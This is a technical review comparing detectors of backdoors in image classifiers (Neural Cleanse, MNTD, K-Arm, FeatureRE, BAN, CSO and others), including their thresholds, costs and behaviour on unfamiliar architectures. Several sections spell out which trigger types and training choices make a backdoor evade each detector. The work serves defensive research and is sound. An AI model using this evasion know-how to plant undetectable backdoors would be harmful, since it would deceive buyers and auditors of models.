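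Backdoored examples don't always make such a difference. Both versions had an AUC of 0.9998 on electricity records with blended triggers, but the one-class version did no better than guessing on film reviews.

Xu and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. One possibility is that the clean shadow models are poor examples of clean suspect models. On CIFAR-10 they are much less accurate than the suspect models, so a clean suspect model may differ from the meta-classifier's clean training examples as much as a backdoored one does.

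Results from BARBIE, Zhang and colleagues' detector, fit this explanation. BARBIE also learns only from clean networks, but it needs the weights of the network under inspection. For each class, it computes middle-layer activations that make the network choose that class. It then mixes the activations of two classes and measures how much of one class's activations it takes to change the output from the other class. The defender records the normal range of these measurements in known clean networks and flags any network whose measurements fall outside it.

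With 60 known clean networks per dataset, BARBIE detected at least 91% of the networks with universal backdoors and flagged fewer than 4% of the clean ones. The known networks had the same architecture and training data as the tested networks, so they matched them much more closely than MNTD's shadow models do. A defender who has only a small set of images can't train networks that match as closely.

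### Where model labels enter K-Arm

Shen and colleagues say that K-Arm "does not require training", so they use TrojAI's training sets as ordinary test data. K-Arm doesn't train a classifier on networks of known status, but it has several adjustable settings, and the only way to find out how they affect accuracy is to run it on such networks.

The K-Arm paper tests the method's settings on 40 randomly chosen networks from round 2, half clean and half backdoored. It tries five size thresholds from 100 to 500, five values of the weight β and ten values of ε, the probability of a random pick. It also tests the two percentages that control pre-screening.

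Each network is 2.5% of a set of 40, so the test can rule out a size threshold of 100 but can't show whether 300 is better than 400. The test was also fairly slow. The full version of K-Arm takes 341 seconds per network in round 2, so one pass over 40 networks takes about 3.8 hours, and testing ten values of ε takes ten passes, or about 38 hours.

The 40 networks seem to come from the same training set that Shen and colleagues later used to report results for round 2. The overlap probably didn't inflate the results much, because the 40 are a small part of that set and K-Arm had a similar AUC in rounds 3 and 4 and on the networks that NIST kept on its server.

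The size threshold most needs checking on a new task because it is a total over the mask. A trigger that covers an entire MNIST image has a size of 784, so a limit of 300 lets a trigger cover 38% of the image. In a TrojAI image, the same limit allows only 0.2%.

The TrojAI competition created another use for model labels, because it required a probability and K-Arm's rule gives only a yes or no. If a detector that is right 90% of the time always states 99% confidence in its verdict, its cross-entropy loss is 0.47, well above the competition's target of about 0.35. If it always states 90%, the loss is 0.325. K-Arm was 90% accurate on the round 1 training set with a loss of 0.32, and 91% accurate in round 3 with a loss of 0.31. These figures suggest that its stated confidence was close to its real accuracy, which the team could have measured only on networks already known to be clean or backdoored.

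### Neural Cleanse's threshold of 2

Neural Cleanse gets its threshold without any model labels, because the clean classes in the same network provide the standard. The anomaly index also has no units. If every trigger in a network were twice as large, the distances from the median and the MAD would both double, and the index would stay the same. Unlike K-Arm's limit of 300, the threshold of 2 can therefore apply to both small digits and large photographs.

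The threshold of 2 is based on the assumption that trigger sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trigger sizes can't be negative and that their distribution isn't symmetric. They cite later work showing that the MAD also works for asymmetric data, which supports using the MAD to measure spread but doesn't justify a threshold of 2.

Zhang and colleagues found that the published thresholds for Neural Cleanse and five other detectors worked extremely poorly on their networks. They set new thresholds using 30% of their clean networks and 30% of their backdoored ones, or 60 of each for a given dataset and attack. They chose each threshold to catch as many backdoored networks as possible while flagging fewer than 5% of the clean ones.

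In that experiment, Neural Cleanse used more information about backdoors than it was designed to use. The false-alarm rate also differs between attacks, even though the clean networks are the same, so Zhang and colleagues apparently set a separate threshold for each attack. A real defender couldn't do this, because they wouldn't know which attack to expect.

### MNTD's missing threshold

Qiu and colleagues found that choosing a threshold for MNTD is difficult, even though the defender has thousands of networks already known to be clean or backdoored. They used the median score of the shadow models as the cut-off, which is reasonable because half of those models have backdoors. They classified 256 clean and 256 backdoored test networks with this cut-off, and repeated the test with five meta-classifiers for each dataset.

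Accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.2% on MNIST and between 49.8% and 52.5% on CIFAR-10. The best result was 269 correct answers out of 512, compared with about 256 for guessing.

For example, the first MNIST meta-classifier gave its shadow models a median score of −4.69, so Qiu and colleagues flagged every test network that scored above that. But the median score of the 512 test networks, which included networks with patch triggers and their clean counterparts, was 15.70, so at least half of them were far above the cut-off.

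The accuracy was exactly 50%, so the cut-off must have flagged as many clean networks as backdoored ones. If this meta-classifier ranked the networks almost perfectly, as MNTD did on the same task in the original paper, that could happen only if it flagged nearly all the networks or nearly none. Half of them scored at least 15.70, so in that case it must have flagged nearly all of the 256 backdoored networks and, wrongly, nearly all of the 256 clean ones.

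AUC can't reveal this problem because adding 20 to every test score would leave the AUC unchanged but could push every clean network over the cut-off. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the scores shift because the shadow models and test networks were trained with different settings.

The defender can't correct for the shift by adding a fixed amount, because its size varies between meta-classifiers. Across the five MNIST meta-classifiers, the median for the shadow models ranged from −4.69 to −0.36, and the median for the patch test ranged from 1.60 to 15.70.

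A cut-off of 15.70 would have worked well in the example, since it flags the top half of the networks and half were backdoored. According to Qiu and colleagues, MNTD's released code sets its cut-off this way, at the median of the test scores. But a defender can't do this for a single network, because the median of one score is the score itself. With many networks, the method works only if about half are backdoored. If a marketplace has 1,000 networks and 10 have backdoors, flagging the top half gives at least 490 false alarms, even if the ranking is perfect.

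Zhang and colleagues' results for MNTD seem to come from the same kind of cut-off. On MNIST networks with a universal patch backdoor, MNTD caught 62.1% of the backdoored networks and flagged 37.8% of the clean ones, a total of 99.9%. In each of 48 combinations of dataset and attack, the two rates add up to between 96% and 101%. They would total 100% if half the test set were backdoored and the detector flagged the half with the highest scores. These false-alarm rates therefore depend on the mix of networks in the test as well as on MNTD.

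To set a usable threshold for one suspect model, the defender would need clean networks trained in much the same way. MNTD's 512 validation models probably wouldn't help, because the defender trains them the same way as the shadow models and their scores should be similarly low.

### When MNTD's preparation pays off

Xu and colleagues trained each MNIST shadow model in about 12 seconds and the meta-classifier in about 125 seconds. The total preparation time is

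4,096 × 12 + 125 = 49,277 seconds

or about 13.7 hours. After that, MNTD inspects each network in 2.6 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse needs no preparation but takes 57.21 seconds per network. Dividing 49,277 by 57.21 gives about 861, so MNTD saves time only if the defender has more than about 860 networks to inspect.

All these networks must do the same task, because the shadow models and queries are made for one kind of image and one list of classes. A defender who has checked 860 digit classifiers needs new shadow models and queries to check a traffic-sign classifier.

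The result depends heavily on the number of shadow models. Xu and colleagues' estimate leaves out the 512 validation models, which would take another 1.7 hours. But they report good results on patches with only 256 shadow models in total.

| Networks trained in advance | Preparation | Break-even with Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 shadow models | 13.7 hours | about 860 networks |
| 4,096 shadow models and 512 validation models | 15.4 hours | about 970 networks |
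| 256 shadow models | 0.9 hours | about 56 networks |

The last row assumes that training the meta-classifier still takes 125 seconds, although it would probably take less with fewer shadow models. The meta-classifier's AUC would also be lower than with the full set.

With MNTD-robust, the defender has to tune new queries for each new set of random weights. If this also takes about 125 seconds, drawing new weights for every network would take longer than running Neural Cleanse, and MNTD-robust would never make up the time spent on the shadow models. It would save time per network only if the defender used the same random weights for at least three networks. Even then, the defender would have to inspect more networks to make up for the shadow models.

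MNIST networks are unusually quick to train, so these figures favour MNTD. Qiu and colleagues say that training a ResNet50, one of the architectures in TrojAI, takes about an hour. At that rate, training even 256 shadow models would take more than ten days on one graphics card. K-Arm could scan over 3,000 networks in that time, at about 290 seconds each. This comparison is rough because the times come from different hardware and because shadow models don't need full training.

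Qiu and colleagues argue that preparing MNTD takes more resources than training a network from scratch, so a customer with those resources might as well train their own network and avoid the risk of a backdoor. This objection is strong if the customer has enough data. But Xu and colleagues designed MNTD for people who don't, and a customer who trained their own network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs would get one about as accurate as the shadow models, which reach 39%. Xu and colleagues also suggest a more suitable user, a marketplace operator who wants to vet the networks on sale. An operator with hundreds of networks for the same task could reuse the same shadow models to check all of them, but would still need a threshold.

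## Does a detector trained on shadow models work on models trained differently?

A meta-classifier learns from networks that the defender trained but has to score networks trained by someone else, who may have used another architecture, more data or a longer training run. These choices change a network's outputs, as a backdoor does, so the meta-classifier may mistake their effects for a backdoor. In published tests, MNTD kept an AUC above 0.8 on some unfamiliar networks and did no better than guessing on others.

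### Traces of the training recipe

A meta-classifier can use any difference between the clean and backdoored shadow models, even one unrelated to the trigger, such as the amount of training. On CIFAR-10, a clean shadow model gets 1,000 weight updates, while a backdoored one gets up to 1,500 because of the added stamped copies. The suspect models in the original tests had the same imbalance, so a meta-classifier that relied partly on the amount of training would have done well, and readers couldn't have detected this shortcut from the results.

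As a related explanation, Qiu and colleagues suspect that the meta-classifier gives high scores to networks that have converged, meaning that more training would hardly change them. They think it detects backdoored networks because the backdoor converges early. Learning a trigger is easier than learning to tell cats from dogs. When Qiu and colleagues reran MNTD's code, the CIFAR-10 test networks classified only about 61% of clean images correctly, but the patch triggers worked 99.7% of the time. A backdoored network has therefore learned one task well while a clean network hasn't yet learned any well. If this explanation is right, a well-trained clean network should get a high score too.

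### New architectures and substitute data

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on unfamiliar architectures using networks that classify ImageNet photographs as dogs or cats. They left out one of six architectures at a time. For each of the other five, they trained 64 shadow models, half of them backdoored, and tested the meta-classifier on 32 networks with the missing architecture. That makes 320 shadow models per test, although the paper gives the total as 640.

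| Architecture left out | AUC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.81 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.84 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.86 |
| MobileNet | 0.88 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.90 |

Each test had 16 clean and 16 backdoored networks, or 256 pairs, so the best and worst results differ by only 22 pairs. MNTD did just as well on MobileNet and GoogLeNet, which had no close relative among the shadow models, as on the two ResNets and two DenseNets, which might have been easier because the shadow models included another version of the same design. The paper has no result for shadow models with the same architecture on this task, so it's unclear how much the change of architecture worsened detection.

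The MNTD paper also tests the detector when the defender's images come from another source. The defender replaced MNIST with USPS, an older collection of 16×16 digit images, enlarged to MNIST's size. Ten hand-picked classes from Tiny ImageNet, shrunk to CIFAR-10's size, replaced CIFAR-10.

| Suspect models | AUC with original data | AUC with substitute data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 0.998 | 0.988 |
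| MNIST, blended | 0.9999 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.920 | 0.834 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.955 | 0.938 |

Shadow models trained on the substitute images were less accurate, at 82% on MNIST and 34% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% and 39% before. Even so, the detector's AUC fell by less than 0.02 in three of the four tests. It fell further in the fourth, on CIFAR-10 patches, where the number of wrongly ranked pairs roughly doubled.

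This is good evidence that shadow models don't need to be trained on the seller's data. However, the suspect models came from the main experiments, where Xu and colleagues trained the clean and backdoored ones with the same settings. AUC doesn't change when every suspect model's score shifts by the same amount, so the test doesn't measure how well the detector works when clean and backdoored networks come from people who train them differently.

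### Changing how the test models are trained

Qiu and colleagues tested whether MNTD works on models trained differently from its shadow models. They did not change the shadow models, but retrained the CIFAR-10 test networks, 256 clean and 256 backdoored, with the same architecture as before. Each time, they changed one training setting for only the clean networks or only the backdoored ones. The table shows which changes lowered the AUC.

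| Setting | Original value | Harmful change to clean networks | Harmful change to backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 4 | More, up to 8 | Fewer, down to 1 |
| Batch size | 100 | Smaller, down to 32 | Larger, up to 400 |
| Share of the training data | 50% | Larger | Smaller |

The changes in the third column train the clean networks more thoroughly, and those in the fourth train the backdoored networks less thoroughly. A smaller batch size belongs in the third column because training updates the weights after every batch. With batches of 32, a clean network gets about 3,100 updates instead of 1,000.

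Training the clean networks for 8 passes instead of 4 lowered the AUC on patch triggers from 96% to almost 50%, the level of random guessing. Training the backdoored networks for one pass instead of 4 lowered the AUC on blended triggers to about 65%.

The first result also shows that the scores depend on more than the number of updates. After 8 passes, a clean network has had 2,000 updates, more than any of the backdoored ones. If only updates mattered, every clean network would score higher than every backdoored one and the AUC would be 0. The backdoor must also have raised the scores, but by no more than four extra passes of ordinary training did.

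Changing only one group is a harsh but realistic test. Networks on a marketplace come from many sellers, and an honest seller has good reason to train for longer than 4 passes. The shadow models are unusual because the defender stops training them early to save time.

Qiu and colleagues then tested networks closer to what a buyer would get. They trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks to convergence on the whole CIFAR-10 training set, using VGG11, a larger architecture than the shadow models had. Each network was trained for 50 passes over the data, or at least 25,000 updates.

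| Clean networks | Backdoored networks | Median score, clean | Median score, backdoored | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 passes | 50 passes | 46.83 | 45.18 | 43.2% |
| 100 passes | 50 passes | 82.86 | 45.18 | 13.3% |

An AUC below 50% means the detector usually scores the clean network higher when it compares a clean network with a backdoored one. With 20 networks in each group, there are 400 such pairs, and at an AUC of 13.3% the backdoored network scored higher in only about 53 of them. Reversing the scores would raise 13.3% to 86.7%, but it would also lower the 96% from the original CIFAR-10 test to 4%. A defender would need networks from the same sellers that are already known to be clean or backdoored to find out whether to reverse the scores.

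The AUC of 43.2% is weaker evidence of a reversal, because with so few networks, a detector that guesses gets an AUC between about 41% and 59% two-thirds of the time. The new architecture also may not be the cause, since the amount of training and the share of the data changed too.

The second row is more informative because only the clean networks' training time changed. Their median score rose from 47 to 83, while their accuracy rose only from 80.0% to 80.7%. One possible reason is that logits often keep growing during training after accuracy has levelled off, and MNTD's released code takes logits as input. None of these studies tested whether rescaling the logits would solve the problem.

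*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), an earlier study that shares authors with this one, reports a similar result. The researchers trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks to convergence. Most of the 40 networks, including clean ones, scored above MNTD's threshold.

### Universal Litmus Patterns on TrojAI networks

Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP) had an AUC of at least 0.90 with ten patterns in its inventors' tests. Shen and colleagues trained it on 500 networks from TrojAI's round 1 training set and submitted it to NIST's server, which ran it on the 100 test networks. It took a tenth of a second per network, but its AUC was only 0.59, which could be due to chance with 100 networks.

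The probabilities ULPs gave were worse than their ranking of the networks. Their cross-entropy loss was 1.18, compared with 0.69 for giving every network a probability of 0.5. A detector would get the same loss as ULPs if it always gave the right answer a probability of 31%, so ULPs must have been confident and wrong about many networks.

Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the classes differ between TrojAI networks. The third output may stand for one sign in one network and a different sign in the next, which makes it harder to find an image that has the same effect on all of them. Second, the classifier seemed to overfit its training networks, and the triggers in TrojAI have few features in common.

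The second reason can't just be that the test triggers were new, because ULPs were also tested on new triggers. But the ULP experiments used only 20 patch triggers in total, and all the networks for each dataset had the same classes. The ULP detector was also trained on more networks. The TrojAI result comes from a single attempt by the developers of a competing detector, so better tuning might have improved it. Still, the training and test networks came from the same distribution, which should have made the task easier than inspecting a stranger's network.

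### Overfitting among TrojAI's competitors

Reese and colleagues describe two later experiments in which the TrojAI programme tested how well its competitors' detectors worked outside the conditions they were built for. In the first, the evaluators ran every detector submitted to rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the networks from all three rounds. They measured cross-entropy loss on a scale from the loss expected from guessing down to the competition's target.

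| Team | Detectors for round 2 | Detectors for round 3 | Detectors for round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue and Rutgers | Good on 2, slightly useful on 3, poor on 4 | Good on 3, several also good on 2, none good on 4 | Good on 4, some also good on 2 and passable on 3 |
| SRI | Good on 2, slightly useful on 3 and 4 | Fairly good on 3, slightly useful on 2 and 4 | Good on 4, poor on 2 and 3 |

The round 3 detectors from a third team, at the chip designer ARM and the University of California San Diego, did well on that round but poorly on the other two. Many other teams did badly even on the round they had entered.

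Only the team from Purdue and Rutgers, where K-Arm was developed, clearly improved at handling other rounds as the competition went on. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, but it is a modest one, because all the networks classified artificial traffic signs and were built by the same organisation within about a year.

The cause of the failures is hard to isolate because the backdoors changed between rounds along with the training. Some detectors might have scored better on AUC, which doesn't penalise poorly calibrated probabilities.

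In the second experiment, the evaluators ran the round 4 detectors on that round's training, test and holdout networks. A detector that has memorised its training networks should do much better on those than on the others. The Purdue and Rutgers team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training set and poorly on the other two. Their fifth did worse on the training set but better on the test and holdout sets, and it was the first to meet the target. SRI's last submission also did worse on the training set and better on the other two than its earlier ones.

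The evaluators also compared the test and holdout results and found no sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

These results apply to more than meta-classifiers. The Purdue and Rutgers team was known for trigger inversion, which doesn't need labelled networks to run, but its submissions could also overfit a labelled training set. Inversion gives a detector fewer ways to memorise networks, but a team can still overfit by adjusting the detector's settings until the training score looks good.

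### Training a meta-classifier to ignore architecture

In *ArcGen*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) try to fix the problem during training. They found that models with different architectures respond so differently to the same queries that their outputs form separate clusters, and a meta-classifier trained on some clusters has no basis for classifying models in the others.

The ArcGen detector uses tuned queries, like MNTD. It passes the suspect model's outputs through two extra layers, called alignment layers, to produce a new list of features, which a classifier then scores. Two additions to the training reduce the information these features contain about the model's architecture.

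The first is an opponent, a small network that tries to identify the architecture from the features. It learns by minimising its own cross-entropy loss, L_arch. Meanwhile, the queries and alignment layers are adjusted to minimise

L_detect − λ·L_arch

where L_detect is the usual loss for telling clean networks from backdoored ones, and λ is set to 1. The minus sign rewards features that help with detection but leave the opponent guessing. With three architectures in equal numbers, an opponent that can only guess has a loss of at least ln 3, or about 1.10.

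In the second addition, the defender trains the same trigger and target class into each architecture and, on every fifth pass of training, pulls the features of these networks closer together. Yang and colleagues also set randomly chosen weights in the shadow models to zero during training, to imitate small differences in structure.

For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, they trained 256 clean and 256 backdoored networks for each of three architectures (a small convolutional network, SENet18 and ResNet18), 1,536 in total. They trained MNTD and ULPs on the same architectures for comparison. The table gives the AUC for patch triggers on three other architectures, which were not used to train any of the detectors.

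| Dataset | Unseen architecture | MNTD | ULPs | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | MobileNetV2 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Traffic signs | ShuffleNetV2 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Traffic signs | EfficientNetB0 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| MNIST | MobileNetV2 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | ShuffleNetV2 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| MNIST | EfficientNetB0 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
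| CIFAR-10 | ShuffleNetV2 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | EfficientNetB0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

ArcGen had the highest AUC in every row, though on MNIST it was sometimes barely ahead. The training additions account for most of the gain. With both removed, ArcGen's AUC on the MobileNetV2 traffic-sign networks fell from 0.94 to 0.59, about the same as MNTD's. Removing only one lowered the AUC much less.

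MNTD also did worse on architectures it had seen than it did in its original tests. Its AUC for CIFAR-10 patches was between 0.68 and 0.71, compared with 0.92 in the original paper. The networks here were much better trained, averaging about 89% accuracy, which fits the suspicion that MNTD benefits from half-trained networks. But one meta-classifier also had to cover three architectures with fewer shadow models, so the better training may not be the only reason for the lower AUC.

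A detector's performance on new architectures depends heavily on which architectures it trained on. Yang and colleagues tried eight combinations on the traffic signs. Plain MNTD's AUC on ShuffleNetV2 was 0.47 after training on the small network and SENet18, but 0.82 after training on MobileNetV2, SENet18 and ResNet18. The second figure is close to what Xu and colleagues found with five large architectures, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Training on the same three architectures raised ArcGen's AUC on EfficientNetB0 from 0.62 to 0.90. Adding a fourth architecture didn't always help, and Yang and colleagues can't yet explain which combinations work.

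Some architectures may be hard to inspect. MM-BD, a detector that needs no shadow models, looks for a class whose logit can rise unusually far above the others. On EfficientNetB0 it had an AUC of 0.49 for traffic signs and 0.45 for CIFAR-10, so a poor result on an unseen architecture isn't always due to the detector's training set.

ArcGen also worked on ten-class ImageNet networks when trained on 384 networks from three convolutional architectures. Its AUC for patch triggers was between 0.80 and 0.88 on three vision transformers, which have a quite different design and process an image as a sequence of patches. The AUC fell to between 0.73 and 0.81 when the suspect models had been trained on ten entirely different classes.

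The defender had 45% of each training set in these experiments, compared with 2% in MNTD's. The CIFAR-10 shadow models were as accurate as the suspect models, so a buyer with that much data wouldn't need to buy a network. Training 1,536 networks took 48 hours on eight graphics cards, which would be 16 days on one. That much training could make sense for a marketplace, but only for tasks with the same number of classes, because ArcGen has to be retrained when that number changes.

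ArcGen also does not answer the objection from Qiu and colleagues. Its training removes differences between architectures, and its experiments vary the architecture, the classes and the attack, but not how long the clean and backdoored networks train. In principle, the opponent could also learn to identify training length, but this would require more shadow models.

In *Prompting the Unseen*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a detector called BPROM using only about 20 shadow models and one kind of attack. BPROM tests how well a network can be adapted to an unrelated task without changing its weights. It surrounds each image from the new task with a border of adjustable pixels and tunes the border until the network classifies the images as well as it can. Huang and colleagues argue that a backdoor makes this harder because the target class shares a boundary with every other class inside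 the network. A meta-classifier then scores the adapted network's outputs. BPROM has to tune the border separately for each suspect model, which takes many more queries than MNTD's ten. A network's training could also affect how well it adapts, so BPROM needs the same test with clean and backdoored networks trained for different lengths of time.

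## Which kinds of backdoor does each detector miss?

Each detector tends to miss the backdoors that break its assumptions. Neural Cleanse assumes a small universal trigger and few infected classes. An all-to-all backdoor breaks both assumptions because its trigger sends each class to a different target class, so a search for one change that sends everything to the same class has no planted trigger to find. Searching each pair of source and target classes separately could help in principle, because only 10 of the 90 pairs in a ten-class network would have a planted trigger, few enough to stand out from the median.

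K-Arm already searches pairs of classes, and it compares each trigger with a fixed size, so it can detect an infected class even when many others are infected. But it can only find a backdoor that a single mask and pattern below the size limit can trigger. Suppose an attacker tints a whole TrojAI image using a mask value of 0.2. The mask has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, which add up to about 30,100, or about 100 times K-Arm's limit of 300. Shen and colleagues describe large triggers as "out of the scope", including composite triggers, which combine natural features from several classes. K-Arm can catch a backdoor with a large trigger only if the network also responds to some smaller change.

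MNTD has no limit on trigger size, but it can detect a backdoor only if the backdoor affects the network's outputs in much the same way as those in the shadow models. It's hard to predict which backdoors meet that condition, so finding out requires tests.

### Attacks missing from MNTD's training

Xu and colleagues first tried new trigger shapes: an apple, a heart, a diagonal, a watermark and marks in the corners. These change many pixels, while the small patches in the shadow models change at most 25. MNTD's AUC ranged from 0.967 to 0.999 on MNIST and from 0.894 to 0.976 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, MNTD detected four of the five shapes better than the ordinary patches, where its AUC was 0.920.

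They then tested three attacks that differ more from the shadow models:

- An all-to-all backdoor has many targets, while each backdoored shadow model has only one.
- The Trojan Attack retrains a finished network on images that the attacker reconstructs from the network itself and stamps with a trigger.
- In a latent attack, the network that the attacker releases doesn't misbehave until the buyer fine-tunes it for a new task.

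The table gives the AUCs. The middle column is for MNTD's one-class version.

| Suspect models | MNTD | MNTD, one-class | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all-to-all | 0.9995 | 0.971 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 0.986 | 0.704 | 0.523 |
| MNIST, Trojan Attack | 0.9999 | 0.5 or less | 0.5 or less |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan Attack | 0.989 | 0.5 or less | 0.531 |
| MNIST, latent | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.950 |
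| CIFAR-10, latent | 0.928 | 0.5 or less | 0.838 |

The backdoored shadow models help MNTD detect attacks that those models don't contain. On CIFAR-10, they raise the AUC for the Trojan Attack from no better than guessing to 0.989.

Neural Cleanse's AUC of 0.523 for all-to-all backdoors on CIFAR-10 isn't evidence of a special weakness against them, because its AUC for ordinary patches was only 0.537 in the same paper. The MNIST results are better evidence, because its AUC there fell from 0.924 for patches to 0.515 for all-to-all backdoors. The Trojan Attack results also conflict with the original Neural Cleanse paper, in which the method detected both Trojan Attack networks. Those networks had 2,622 classes instead of 10, which gives the outlier test many more to compare, but neither paper tests whether that explains the difference.

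The latent attack result applies to a buyer who fine-tunes first and scans afterwards. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned both the shadow models and the suspect models before running the detector, so the test doesn't show whether MNTD can find the backdoor while it is still dormant.

All of these attacks also use a fixed pattern in a fixed place, which the stamping formula can describe with a mask and a pattern. Triggers that can't be described this way are harder to detect.

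### Triggers that aren't patches

A warping trigger bends the whole image slightly. As with filters and input-dependent triggers, the change to a pixel depends on the rest of the image or the other colours at that point, so a search for one mask and one pattern can't reproduce the trigger.

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022; not the Neural Cleanse team) introduces FeatureRE, a detector that searches inside the network. The researchers found that images containing the trigger set a small group of neurons to nearly the same values, however different the images look. FeatureRE looks for that group.

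FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image x into a list of features a = A(x), and the second part, B, turns the features into a class. The search then stamps the features instead of the pixels:

a′ = (1 − m)·a + m·t

Here m marks the suspicious features and t holds the values that the trigger gives them. FeatureRE looks for an m and t that make B output the candidate class.

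Pixels have a natural range and a visible size, but features have neither, so this search could easily find values that no image produces. FeatureRE therefore also trains a small image-editing network, F, to act as the trigger, and sets t to the average features of the edited images. The search has three limits:

- F may change each image only slightly.
- The marked features must have nearly the same values in all the edited images.
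- The mask may cover only about 5% of the features.

FeatureRE flags the network if the resulting change to the features works on more than 80% of images. It doesn't compare classes, so it avoids the problem that arises when many classes are infected. It needs white-box access and about 10 clean images per class.

Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with K-Arm on CIFAR-10, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each attack. The table shows how many of the backdoored networks each method detected.

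| Trigger | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20 | 20 |
| Filter | 0 | 18 |
| Warping | 9 | 18 |
| Input-dependent | 2 | 19 |

K-Arm flagged no clean networks, and FeatureRE flagged one of the 20 in each test. K-Arm's score of zero on filters fits the scope its developers set. It did much worse on input-dependent triggers than in its developers' paper, where pre-screening alone identified all eight such networks. But the developers had raised one of the pre-screening limits for that test, while Wang, Mei and colleagues used the default settings.

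They also tested the two detectors that learn from example models against warping triggers. Universal Litmus Patterns caught only 1 of 20 backdoored networks. MNTD's meta-classifier caught 16 of 20 but wrongly flagged 4 of the 20 clean ones. Its accuracy was therefore 80%, compared with 95% for FeatureRE. MNTD flagged half of the 40 networks, which suggests that the cut-off was again the median of the test scores. Still, MNTD ranked most of these networks correctly, although its shadow models normally contain no warping triggers.

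### Why searching the features can miss a simple patch

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that FeatureRE and two later detectors that also search the features can do worse than Neural Cleanse on simple patches. They suggest that patches leave a weaker trace in the features than more elaborate triggers do.

To test this, they split each backdoored network's features into those most useful for correct classification and the rest. When the network used only the remaining features, its loss on clean images was 0.26 for a patch backdoor and 2.34 for a warping one. In the patch case, the remaining features still led mostly to the right class, so there was no separate group of backdoor features for a detector to find.

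The paper's own detector, BAN, combines this split with changes to the network's weights. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by a number close to 1, chosen to make the network misclassify as many clean images as possible. The errors are spread over many classes in a clean network but tend to concentrate in the target class in a backdoored one, because the backdoor makes it easier to push images into that class.

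The effect varied a lot between runs, so BAN also learns a feature mask m by minimising

loss(using m) − loss(using 1 − m) + λ·|m|

The mask selects the features the network needs to classify clean images, and the last term keeps the mask small. Without that term, the mask can grow to cover nearly every feature, leaving almost none to inspect. BAN then runs the altered network on only the features outside the mask and flags the network if its predictions are concentrated in one class.

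Xu, Liu and colleagues tested 20 networks of each kind on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many ResNet18 networks each detector flagged.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Patch | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Blended picture | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Warping | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| Input-dependent | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Reduced colours | 0 | 12 | 20 |

Across three architectures, the average accuracy was 60.6% for Neural Cleanse, 72.5% for FeatureRE and 97.2% for BAN. FeatureRE did noticeably worse here than in its developers' own tests, where it caught all 20 patches and 18 of 20 warping triggers. BAN's figures also come from its developers, so they may be lower when someone else runs it.

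Neural Cleanse caught every blended trigger, even though these cover the whole image. Its search may have found a smaller change that had the same effect, as it did with the Trojan Attack. A large trigger therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will evade a search for small ones.

BAN doesn't search class by class, so it is also faster, taking 56 seconds per CIFAR-10 network compared with 298 for FeatureRE. In another test, it detected all 20 networks whose triggers were label-specific and input-dependent, while Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE detected none.

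### Weak backdoors and strong classes

A detector that compares classes can give wrong results when a network is lightly poisoned or when a clean class has strong features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* proposes addressing both problems by excluding each class's own features from the comparison.

The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which scores an image y for class k by the product w·y, where w is the list of weights for class k. Suppose the feature space has three directions, one for class A's features, one for class B's and one for the trigger. Class A is clean and has strong features, with weights (5, 0, 0). Class B is the target, with weights (0, 3, 2).

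For an input of length 1, the highest possible score for a class is the length of its weight list. That is 5 for A and √(9 + 4), or about 3.6, for B, so A looks more suspicious even though it is the clean class. If the detector is not allowed to use a class's own direction when it searches that class, the highest score for A drops to 0, while B, the target class, still reaches 2 because of the trigger.

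Real networks aren't this tidy, so the method, called CSO, uses a penalty instead of a ban. For each candidate class, it uses about 10 clean images to find the features that identify the class, then adds a penalty to the detector's usual objective whenever the search produces similar features. CSO works with any detector that optimises a score for each class, including Neural Cleanse and the logit-based MM-BD.

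The researchers tested 10 clean CIFAR-10 networks and 10 backdoored ones for each attack, running each detector five times. They kept the share of poisoned images close to the minimum each attack needed. A detection counted only if the detector also named the right target class. The table gives the percentage of correct results, with the share of mislabelled training images in brackets.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | with CSO | MM-BD | with CSO |
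|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72 | 70 | 86 | 96 |
| Universal patch (0.1%) | 90 | 100 | 82 | 92 |
| Universal warping (5%) | 26 | 54 | 90 | 88 |
| Universal input-dependent (5%) | 44 | 74 | 76 | 84 |
| Universal reduced colours (1%) | 0 | 18 | 0 | 36 |
| Label-specific patch (0.1%) | 94 | 90 | 66 | 96 |
| Strictly label-specific patch (0.1%) | 48 | 66 | 40 | 70 |

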